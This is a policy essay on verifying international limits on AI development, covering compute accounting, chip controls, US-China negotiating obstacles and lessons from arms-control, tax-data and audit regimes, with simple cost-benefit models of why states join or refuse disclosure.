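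The company declares that it spent 1.2 million chip-hours answering customers' questions with an existing model and 100,000 training a small, permitted one. The remaining 140,000 were idle. For each piece of work, it gives Northland's inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the program, the data and the results. If the company later altered any of these, the hash would no longer match, but the inspectors cannot reconstruct the model from the hash.

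The inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They then choose ten pieces of the declared work at random. The company repeats these on a small, sealed computer system that experts from both countries have examined. The system shows the inspectors only whether the results match the hashes and how much chip time the work needed. They never see the model's weights, its training data or the company's methods.

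To hide a forbidden run, the company would have to use its 140,000 idle chip-hours and fake at least 560,000 of the 1.3 million it declared, or 43%. If the pieces of declared work are equal in size, the chance that ten random checks would all miss the fakes is 0.57<sup>10</sup>, about 0.4%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this method as "compute accounting".

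Inspectors would still have to add up the idle hours over time and across sites, because five months of them would be enough for a forbidden run. The company could also declare the same calculation several times but perform it only once, which would free the other chips for secret work. Inspectors would therefore need to look for duplicates as well as false results.

### What exists and what needs research

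The method in the example is not ready for use between rival states. The table combines the findings of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with those of Baker and colleagues.

| Part of a verification system | State of development |
|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Possible now, if the host admits inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence | Largely available, but nobody knows how well they would work |
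| Limits on data links between groups of chips | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Sealed computer systems that both sides trust | Still to be built |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need research, manufacture and testing |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

The limits on data links are promising because training needs much faster connections than ordinary use does. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, whereas chips running a model for a user send out only some text. Engineers could give a group of 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could then serve customers but would be of little use in a larger training run.

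Progress on chip security has been slow. A report from early 2024 estimated that features good enough for wary rival states would take two to five years to develop. Scher and colleagues, writing in late 2025, knew of no significant progress and still expected the work to take another two to five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably develop and test one design, a secure processor attached to an existing chip, in less than two years. Without this technology, inspectors could often get the same assurance by entering the building where the chips are kept, but that exposes more secrets.

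None of these devices can monitor a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. By the arithmetic in the example, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a forbidden run in about a month. This makes the low limit in the draft treaty much harder to enforce than a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, which the same chips would need about eight years to reach.

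### Domestic rules first

Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that there is currently no path to global governance of advanced AI. He cites the weakening of international institutions, the rivalry between the United States and China in almost everything, and every country's right to decide how it uses a general-purpose technology. Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, would put American effort into domestic rules that other countries could copy. If an opportunity for cooperation came, the United States could then offer rules that already worked.

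Ball proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models. Ball thinks companies would share secrets more willingly with a neutral private body than with a regulator, and that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do.

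This is sensible advice about where to begin, because an American government that collects no test results has none to exchange. But Ball wants the private bodies to compete, each with its own standards, and two governments can compare models only if both run the same tests. Companies might also resist letting Beijing see files they gave an auditor in confidence. To keep an international agreement possible, Congress could require a small set of common tests and decide in advance which results the government may share.

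Another problem is that Washington might not realize it needed an agreement until after a serious accident. Negotiations might then go faster, as they did after Chernobyl, but the technical work on verification would still take years.

### Pacing the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for coordination in an essay published on 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, the essay proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" is part of the same debate.

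The obvious objection to a slowdown that starts in America is that it would not bind Chinese developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They favour a halt, so they had no reason to make a pause by one country look futile. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also face antitrust claims. Ball warns that even sharing safety information could carry that risk.

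These objections apply mainly to Amodei's second and third steps. Evaluators inside a company would not slow it down much, and they would gain experience that an international regime would need. They could also show a sceptical foreign government how outsiders might work in a laboratory without stealing from it. But they would not send their findings abroad unless the company or a law allowed it, so the first step would not by itself lead to the third.

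A call to slow down may also sound self-serving from a leading AI company, which has less to lose than companies further behind if everyone stops. Chinese officials would have particular reason to suspect this motive.

### Why China might refuse to slow down

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed forming exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Chinese officials clearly had American chip controls in mind. According to Baker and colleagues, Beijing has also retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid arguments in China that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. A government that holds this view would see a slowdown as a way to preserve the American lead.

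Scher and colleagues can reply that their treaty would hold both countries to the same limit, far below what the best American laboratories can do. The United States would lose the benefit of being ahead in the next generation of AI, and China would gain a veto over any medium-sized American training run, which no other proposal offers it.

The reply is only partly convincing, because the draft limits training much more than use. If both countries stopped training new models but kept running old ones, American companies could serve many more customers and run many more agents than Chinese companies, because they have far more computing power. China might reasonably ask for a larger share of the world's chips as part of the bargain. The draft lets the council limit total chip production but includes no commitment to even out the countries' existing stocks.

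China also distrusts oversight that relies on American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips that report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door. China would be just as suspicious of any verification device unless Chinese engineers could inspect the design and perhaps help build it.

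### The fear that a rival would cheat or learn too much

Washington and Beijing each worry that the other would sign and then cheat. Scher and colleagues expect each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A small violation could matter a great deal if a secret breakthrough gave one side a decisive advantage.

Supporters usually answer that inspectors do not need to catch every violation, because a large secret project needs chips, electricity, builders and researchers, and any of these could expose it. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough for a foreign intelligence service to notice if many of the best ones disappeared. Their draft would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Whistleblowing would deter a large project more than a small one, and would work less well in China, where an employee who contacted a foreign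 inspector could face spying charges. A state also has less reason to cheat if it thinks that success would endanger its own population.

The fear of revealing too much is harder to answer for this treaty. Developers would have to show the technical body all the code and data for each medium-sized training run. Inspectors could not carry files away, and countries would not get access to each other's models. But the body must also give Washington and Beijing all the information it receives, and the text does not clearly exempt what its staff learn from the code. Scher and colleagues could point out that these runs may use only techniques on an approved list, so the code should contain few new secrets, but the training data could still be valuable.

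Compute accounting would expose much less, and either government could propose it without the rest of the treaty. China has already let American inspectors read complete audit files under rules that restrict what they take away. But a sealed system that checks a model's training has to hold the model temporarily, and a company could lose its most valuable asset if the seal were flawed. Neither government is likely to take that risk until its own experts have spent a long time trying to break into the system.

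### Whether withholding chips still has force

All three proposals use chips as an inducement, which will work only while China cannot make enough of its own. Belfield says China's ability to do so is "years if not decades away". Ball considers a rival Chinese chip industry inevitable and thinks export controls have made Beijing invest in it more heavily. He adds that new conditions, such as tracking devices inside chips, would strengthen Beijing's incentive to invest.

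The evidence suggests that denying China chips can no longer keep it from training large models but can still limit how widely it uses them. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about five weeks at ordinary efficiency, if Epoch AI's estimate of the centre's size is right. But China still has only a small share of the world's AI computing power, and it needs chips to serve its companies and consumers as well as to train models.

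China will struggle to catch up in the quantity of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the specialized memory AI chips need. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so China cannot rely on a stockpile. Better access to these chips would therefore still have some value to China.

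China may not consider access to American chips worth accepting inspections, however. In 2025, after Washington allowed resumed sales of the H20, a weakened chip, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. This suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress for a time to depend less on American suppliers, though it doesn't show that China would turn down the best chips.

Chips remain a stronger inducement for countries that cannot make them, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states. If the United States and China both backed a regime, they could probably use chips to bring in most of the others. Bringing those countries in would be harder if China stayed out and Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers, because they would have a second supplier.

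Washington would also have to offer China the chips, after tightening its controls as recently as November 2026, and persuade Beijing that the next president would not cut them off. The draft treaty would partly meet this need, since members could normally buy chips from one another. But sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's unanimous approval. China would therefore get easier access to chips it is learning to replace with its own, but the United States could still veto sales of the equipment China most needs to do so.

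## What led states to accept or decline

None of the proposed AI regimes has any members yet, so the best guide to whether states would join one is how they responded to earlier demands for disclosure. The table lists twelve responses, using the same scale as before, from dialogue (1) to inspection (5). The ratings are rough judgements, and another reader of the same evidence could place several of them one step higher or lower.

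| Case | State | Choice | Level | Unilateral alternative | Exposure cost | Outside leverage | Domestic support | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | United States | Declined the common standard | 4 | Strong: its own reporting law | Low | Weak: EU blacklist threat | Weak: Congress and banks opposed | None |
| Bank accounts | EU states | Accepted, 2014 | 4 | Weak | Low | Strong: US tax on banks, EU law | Strong in most states | US law of 2010 |
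| Bank accounts | China | Accepted; exchanges since 2018 | 4 | Weak | Low | Weak | Unknown | Common standard of 2014 |
| Company audits | China | Accepted, 2022 | 5 | None that kept the US listings | Medium | Strong: expulsion from US markets | Unknown, but listed companies stood to gain | US law of 2020 |
| Civilian nuclear plants | United States | Accepted, with a security exclusion | 5 | Weak | Low | Medium: allies' reluctance to sign the treaty | Strong | Treaty talks, 1967 |
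| Missile bases | Soviet Union | Accepted, 1987 | 5 | Medium: satellites | High, later judged lower | Medium: cost of the arms race | Leader in favour, military wary | Gorbachev's rise, 1985 |
| Missile bases | United States | Accepted for declared sites, 1987 | 5 | Medium: satellites | Medium | Weak | Strong for limited inspections | Soviet change of position |
| Nuclear arsenal | China | Declined | 5 | Medium: satellites | High | Weak | Unknown | None |
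| Chemical plants | United States | Accepted, 1997 | 5 | Medium: intelligence | Low | Medium: trade restrictions | Strong among large producers | Treaty about to take effect |
| Biological sites | United States | Declined, 2001 | 5 | Medium: intelligence | High | Weak | Weak: drug companies opposed | Deadline on a draft text |
| International AI bodies | United States and China | Each joined mainly its own group | 1–3 | Medium: domestic rules, published models | Low | Weak | Mixed | Bletchley summit, 2023 |
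| AI incident channel | United States and China | Agreed in principle, 2026 | 2 | Weak for unreleased models | Medium | Weak | Presidents in favour, but no US reporting law | Fear of misuse by hackers |

Domestic AI rules have no row because they require no disclosure from the state that makes them. They count towards that state's unilateral alternative.

Intrusiveness alone is a poor predictor of whether states accept oversight. States accepted inspection in five of the seven rows at intrusiveness level 5, yet the United States refused a routine exchange of bank data. The United States has sometimes reciprocated, admitting inspectors to nuclear plants, missile bases and chemical factories. In its two clear refusals, over bank accounts and biological sites, organised business opposed the regime and the country lost little by staying out. Exposure cost was high in one of those cases and low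 in the other, so a low exposure cost was not enough to make the United States join.

China accepted disclosure about private depositors and listed companies but refused it for its warheads. These three decisions are consistent with many explanations. A simple one is that Beijing protects military secrets more carefully than commercial ones.

### Catching a cheat without exposing everything else

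The best-developed explanation comes from arms control. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that rivals pass up agreements that would save them money on weapons because inspectors would also see things that are unrelated to the agreement and could help an enemy. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat, incomplete because a state can prove its innocence by letting inspectors go anywhere.

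Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state rewards restraint by conceding more in their disputes, and withdraws the reward if it catches the other cheating. The promise not to arm holds if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance of detecting a secret programme in one period, and λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer, G is the gain from a successful weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The factor δ, slightly below 1, makes next year's gains and losses count for a little less than today's. The left side is what a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Success appears on both sides because the watching state notices a finished weapon and withdraws the reward.

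Suppose a programme costs 0.18, has a 20% chance of success each year and would bring a gain of 7 if it succeeded. The reward is worth 3 and δ is 0.9. The expected gain from cheating is 0.9 × 0.2 × 7 − 0.18, or 1.08. The expected loss, 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 3, reaches 1.08 when τ is 0.25. The watching state therefore needs at least a 25% chance each year of catching the programme.

If the watching state's satellites give it the 25% chance of detection it needs, the two states can agree without inspectors. If they give only 10%, the other state has to admit inspectors, who must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if that danger begins once access is wide enough to give a 20% chance of detection, because the watching state needs 25%. If managed access raised the threshold to 40%, any arrangement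 between 25% and 40% would suit both states.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else, however tempting the weapon. Complete inspection would then leave neither side militarily worse off than it would be without an agreement, and both would save money. On this view, trust between rivals matters much less than having inspections that reveal cheating but little else.

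In the 1990s, UN inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed visits, mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government could likewise refuse to open an AI laboratory that contained nothing forbidden.

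The theory also fits several rows of the table. American officials thought biological inspections would detect little and expose a lot, and declined them. China still regards uncertainty about its warheads as part of their protection. The 1987 missile treaty became possible partly because American officials redesigned the inspections. They devised a missile factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

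Soviet leaders' opinion of their secrets had changed more than the secrets themselves. Coe and Vaynman report that the political leadership came to believe the military was resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. This account is plausible, but it shows a weakness in the theory. If exposure is whatever leaders believed it to be, a historian who knows the outcome can usually find evidence that fits the theory.

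Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the bank-account case less well. Sharing account data exposed almost no state secrets, and the United States still declined. The theory concerns weapons and treats each state as a single actor, so it cannot be expected to explain a bankers' lobby. But Coe and Vaynman also argue that domestic disputes over arms control are difficult only because inspection usually exposes too much. An AI treaty would face opposition from officials guarding secrets and from companies guarding revenue, and inspections that revealed less would reduce only part of that opposition.

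How severe the problem is depends on what else is at a site and how hard it is to distinguish the forbidden activity from ordinary work. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases, where inspectors might have identified targets for a future attack. A commercial data centre with only civilian customers would be one of the easier AI sites to open to inspectors, and much easier than a laboratory that also works for the armed forces. The theory also predicts that inspection will be harder for a secretive government to accept than for an open one, because inspectors can learn more that is not already public. China therefore generally has more to fear than the United States, although the most valuable secrets about frontier models are probably in American laboratories.

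### International bodies that can keep secrets

States can reduce their exposure by giving the information to someone other than the rival. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson study cases where a state has information that would help settle whether someone broke a rule, but that others could use against it. The state may lose a spy, a satellite's secrecy or a company's market if it publishes the information, but a violation may go unpunished if it doesn't. Removing the secret parts often fails too, because other governments then have less reason to believe the rest.

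During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that pointed to mass graves, and Serbian leaders could then return to destroy the evidence. The international war crimes tribunal later developed rules to protect the intelligence it received. The United States, which had long argued with the tribunal over classified evidence, supplied material that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević.

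Carnegie and Carson conclude that an international body should sometimes withhold information from its own members. It can receive a secret, check it and announce only its conclusion. In their data, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information. They admit that such secrecy conflicts with demands for open institutions, and that governments can decide whom the body scrutinises by choosing which secrets to send it.

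The table gives the theory moderate support. The United States accepted both the chemical and nuclear inspectorates, which have strict confidentiality duties. But the rejected biological protocol also included protections for company secrets. Confidentiality may therefore be necessary for many states to join, but it isn't sufficient.

The theory is also about a slightly different decision. In its typical case, a state already deals with an organisation and is deciding whether to report another country's violation. Under reciprocal AI oversight, a state would report on itself. The nearest example in Carnegie and Carson is Canada, which Brazil accused in 1998 of subsidising its aircraft industry. The Canadian government withheld many records that might have helped to clear it. A government could also withhold an AI developer's test results, even if they showed that the model was safe.

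The planned US-China incident channel has no intermediary, so each country's warnings would go directly to its rival. Alternatively, two rival states could send their test results to a joint body, which would tell each state only whether the other's model had passed an agreed safety test, without revealing the other's scores or methods.

The difficulty is that both states must trust the joint body. Coe and Vaynman consider a third-party monitor the most direct way around the problem of exposure, but only if both states believe it is impartial and the rival cannot penetrate it. The inspectors in Iraq did not meet those conditions. A body that held secrets about every frontier model would be a target for the world's best intelligence services, and neither Washington nor Beijing would rely on its security without a good deal of evidence. They would more readily trust it with a list of results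 than with the models themselves.

### Agreements that ask for little

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) offers a less flattering explanation for why states join some regimes. It responds to scholars who had noticed that states usually keep their treaties, even when nobody punishes violations. Those scholars concluded that punishment matters little, and that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or unexpected change.

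Downs and colleagues compare this to a school official who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after their rehearsals are cut, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music, just as governments may keep their treaties because they choose easy ones. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway.

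Deeper agreements need stronger penalties. In one example, two countries each begin with 100% tariffs, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as the agreed cuts get larger. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut much above 37%. The strategic arms agreements of the 1970s fit this pattern, since they had little enforcement and left room for most of the weapons each side already planned to build. When world trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, retaliation against violators also became easier to authorise.

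The argument concerns compliance, but it is reasonable to infer that states also join shallow agreements more readily. The AI bodies, for example, have attracted many members, but they require almost no disclosure and have no serious penalties. The audit agreement required far more of China and carried an almost automatic punishment for refusal.

The same agreement can also be shallow for one state and deep for another, depending on how much each would have to change. The common standard on bank accounts required little of China, where few foreigners hide money, but it would have required the United States to pass a new law and risk losing deposits. An agreement to report the results of dangerous-capability tests would likewise require little change from a government that already collects them, but a lot from one that doesn't. Washington could make a future AI agreement easier for the United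 States to join by first requiring such reports at home.

The 1987 missile treaty is harder to explain because it was deep and no outside authority enforced it. Downs and colleagues suggest that it and the later arms cuts look deeper than they were because they are compared with the earlier behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer exists. This explanation fits the cuts of the 1990s better than the 1987 treaty, which was signed while that system was still in place. Each superpower could also have penalised cheating, in a sense, by rebuilding its own missiles. Two AI powers could threaten each other similarly if both kept the ability to resume a suspended training run.

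The two theories disagree about the naval treaties between the world wars. Coe and Vaynman count them as a success because the powers limited battleships without inspectors. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily count them. Limits on land and air forces would have needed inspection, which Britain resisted, partly because inspectors might have discovered what a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". But Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and they report that one Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20%. Their most striking example, the battleship *Yamato*, is weaker evidence of cheating because Japan began building it after leaving the treaties.

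Both can be right, because outsiders could count ships reliably but could not weigh them. Similarly, outsiders overseeing AI would probably find it easier to locate a data centre than to know what its chips are doing.

The three theories explain little about timing. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that leadership changes and unrest can make arms control possible by making a rival's behavior less predictable. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk, but insist on intensive verification. The missile treaty fits this argument well, but the audit agreement doesn't, because Xi Jinping had already led China for almost a decade when it was signed. A deadline seems to have mattered more for the audit agreement, as it did when the chemical weapons treaty was about to take effect without the United States. No change of leader is driving the US-China incident channel, and there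 is no penalty for delaying it.

### A simple rule for joining

The explanations fit together more easily if one treats joining as a sum. The rule below is an illustration with invented numbers. It does not come from any of the works above. A state joins if

I + R + M − X − D > U

- I is the value of the information it would receive.
- R is the value of other states' restraint.
- M is the market access it would gain, or the penalty it would avoid.
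- X is the exposure cost.
- D is the domestic cost, such as new laws and opposition from companies.
- U is the value of its unilateral alternative.

| Invented case | I | R | M | X | D | Sum | U | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank data | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Decline |
| Audits | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | Accept |
| Rival AI states | 6 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 3 | −1 | 2 | Decline |
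| Rival AI states with managed access | 6 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | Accept |

In the bank-data case, a state would receive a great deal of information and expose no secrets, but its own law already supplies nearly all of that information. The sum is positive, so the regime is worth something to the state, but the state declines because its alternative is worth more. The term I includes everything the regime would supply, even what the state could get alone, and U subtracts that part again. Counting only the additional information would make I equal to 1 and U equal to 0. The sum would then be −2, and the state would still decline.

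In the audit case, the state wants nothing from the other side and would rather keep its records closed. It accepts because its companies would otherwise lose a valuable market. If the penalty were worth 8 instead of 12, the sum would be 0 and the state would refuse. The main weakness of regimes that depend on a threat is that they don't change the state's opinion of disclosure, so it may stop cooperating when the market loses its value.

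Each of the rival AI states wants the other's information and, even more, its restraint, but the risk to its own secrets outweighs both. That risk, X, must fall below 9 before either will join, so cutting it from 12 to 10 would not change their decisions, but cutting it to 5 would. Small confidence-building steps could therefore seem to fail for years before one changed a decision.

The last acceptance in the table is fragile because X and R are connected. Managed access protects secrets by letting inspectors see less, which may also make it easier for a state to cheat. If it reduced the value of the other side's restraint (R) from 8 to 4, the sum would be 2, no better than staying out. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem. A good inspection method has to lower X much more than it lowers R, as the factory sensor of 1987 probably did.

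The rule puts very different things on one scale, which officials rarely do. It also treats each state as a single actor, although the people who bear D are often not the people who receive I, and a minority of U.S. senators can block a treaty even if the national sum is strongly positive. Finally, it treats each state's decision separately, although R depends on whether the rival joins and complies.

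### How a state can create a regime and stay out of it

An extraterritorial rule can raise both U and M. It raises U for the state that makes it, because that state now gets information on its own authority. It raises M for other states, because cooperation protects their companies from a penalty.

Suppose Northland values a common system for sharing bank data at 7, as in the table, and its alternative at 3, so it would join. But if it first passes a law that taxes foreign banks unless they report its citizens' accounts, its alternative becomes worth 9, and it loses interest in a common system.

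Southland would receive no information under Northland's law, and making its banks report would cost it 6. But it would avoid a penalty worth 8, so it gains 2 overall and agrees. Southland next considers sharing data with its other neighbours, which would give it information worth 5. Before Northland's law, the domestic cost would have been 6, and Southland would have declined. Its banks now have the necessary computer systems, so the remaining cost is 2 and the net gain is 3. Southland and its neighbours create a common system, and Northland does not join.

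The sharing of bank account data followed a similar course. GAO's *Foreign Asset Reporting* says that no international platform for it existed when the American law was new. The United States and other countries agreed on an electronic format, and the OECD later modelled the transmission system for the common standard on the American one. The United States thus helped build much of the infrastructure for a regime it then stayed out of. Hakelberg calls the American approach bullying, but the rule suggests that even a less aggressive government might have stayed out once it had the information.

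Noked expected the other members to amend the common standard if the United States needed changes to keep receiving the same information. That would remove one reason for the country to stay out, but would give it little that it lacked.

The effect is weaker if a state needs another government's consent to get the information its domestic rule requires. The American audit law could expel Chinese companies from the market, but the United States still had to reach an agreement with China before its inspectors could read the files.

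AI rules fall between these cases. The European Union can use its AI Act to obtain documents about models on the European market, which gives it a better alternative to joining. But the Act might also help other governments build a common reporting system, because developers that have already prepared those documents could share them with little extra work. The EU would be less likely than the United States to stay out of such a system because it has fewer frontier secrets to protect.

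If the United States passed a strong law on model testing, the bank-account pattern could repeat. Other countries might copy the tests and exchange the results, while the United States relied on its own law and did not share its developers' results. But it would still have a reason to negotiate, because its law could not cover unreleased Chinese models.

Export controls raise M only if the state imposing them is willing to lift them in return for disclosure. Denying chips to China unconditionally gives Beijing nothing to gain by cooperating.

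### How far the past applies to AI

Twelve rows are too few for a statistical test of six possible causes, and the rows are not independent. For example, the American bank law led to the common standard, and the chemical weapons treaty was the model for the biological draft. Knowing what a state decided also makes it easier to rate its leverage or exposure. The table can still help to reject overly broad explanations, such as the idea that great powers never admit inspectors, but it can't establish how much each cause contributed.

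The table's acceptance rate probably also overstates how often states agree to disclose, because governments tend to negotiate over issues they think they might settle, and demands that officials dropped after one unpromising meeting left little record.

The superpowers owned the missiles they agreed to count, but private companies own most frontier AI models, so inspection threatens commercial secrets as well as national security. Private ownership might make some sites easier to open to inspectors, because a company's data centre holds fewer state secrets than a missile base. But the same technology serves civilian and military customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma that states want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

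Models are also easy to copy, so inspecting them carries a risk of theft that counting missiles does not. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. Even a small chance of such a loss can lead a state to decline. If inspection brought a 5% chance of a theft worth 100 points, it would add 5 to X. The sum for the rival AI states with managed access would fall from 6 to 1, and they would decline. Copying also makes restraint harder to verify. Baker and colleagues restrict their verification methods to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Those methods could detect a large training run but might miss a small group using a stolen model.

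Any agreed rule is likely to go out of date because AI develops so quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a computing limit, or a certain score on a risk test, without establishing that it was safe. Someone still has to decide whether the limit addresses the danger, and reconsider as methods change. None of the older inspection regimes had to revise its central measurements every few months.

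However, rapid AI progress could make some disclosure easier. A missile's design can stay secret and useful for decades, but a rival may learn little about this year's best model from last year's test results. Two rivals might therefore exchange older results, which would expose much less about their current models. Older results would also be less useful as warnings, so a delay long enough to satisfy the security services could leave the other side with very little reason to ask for them.
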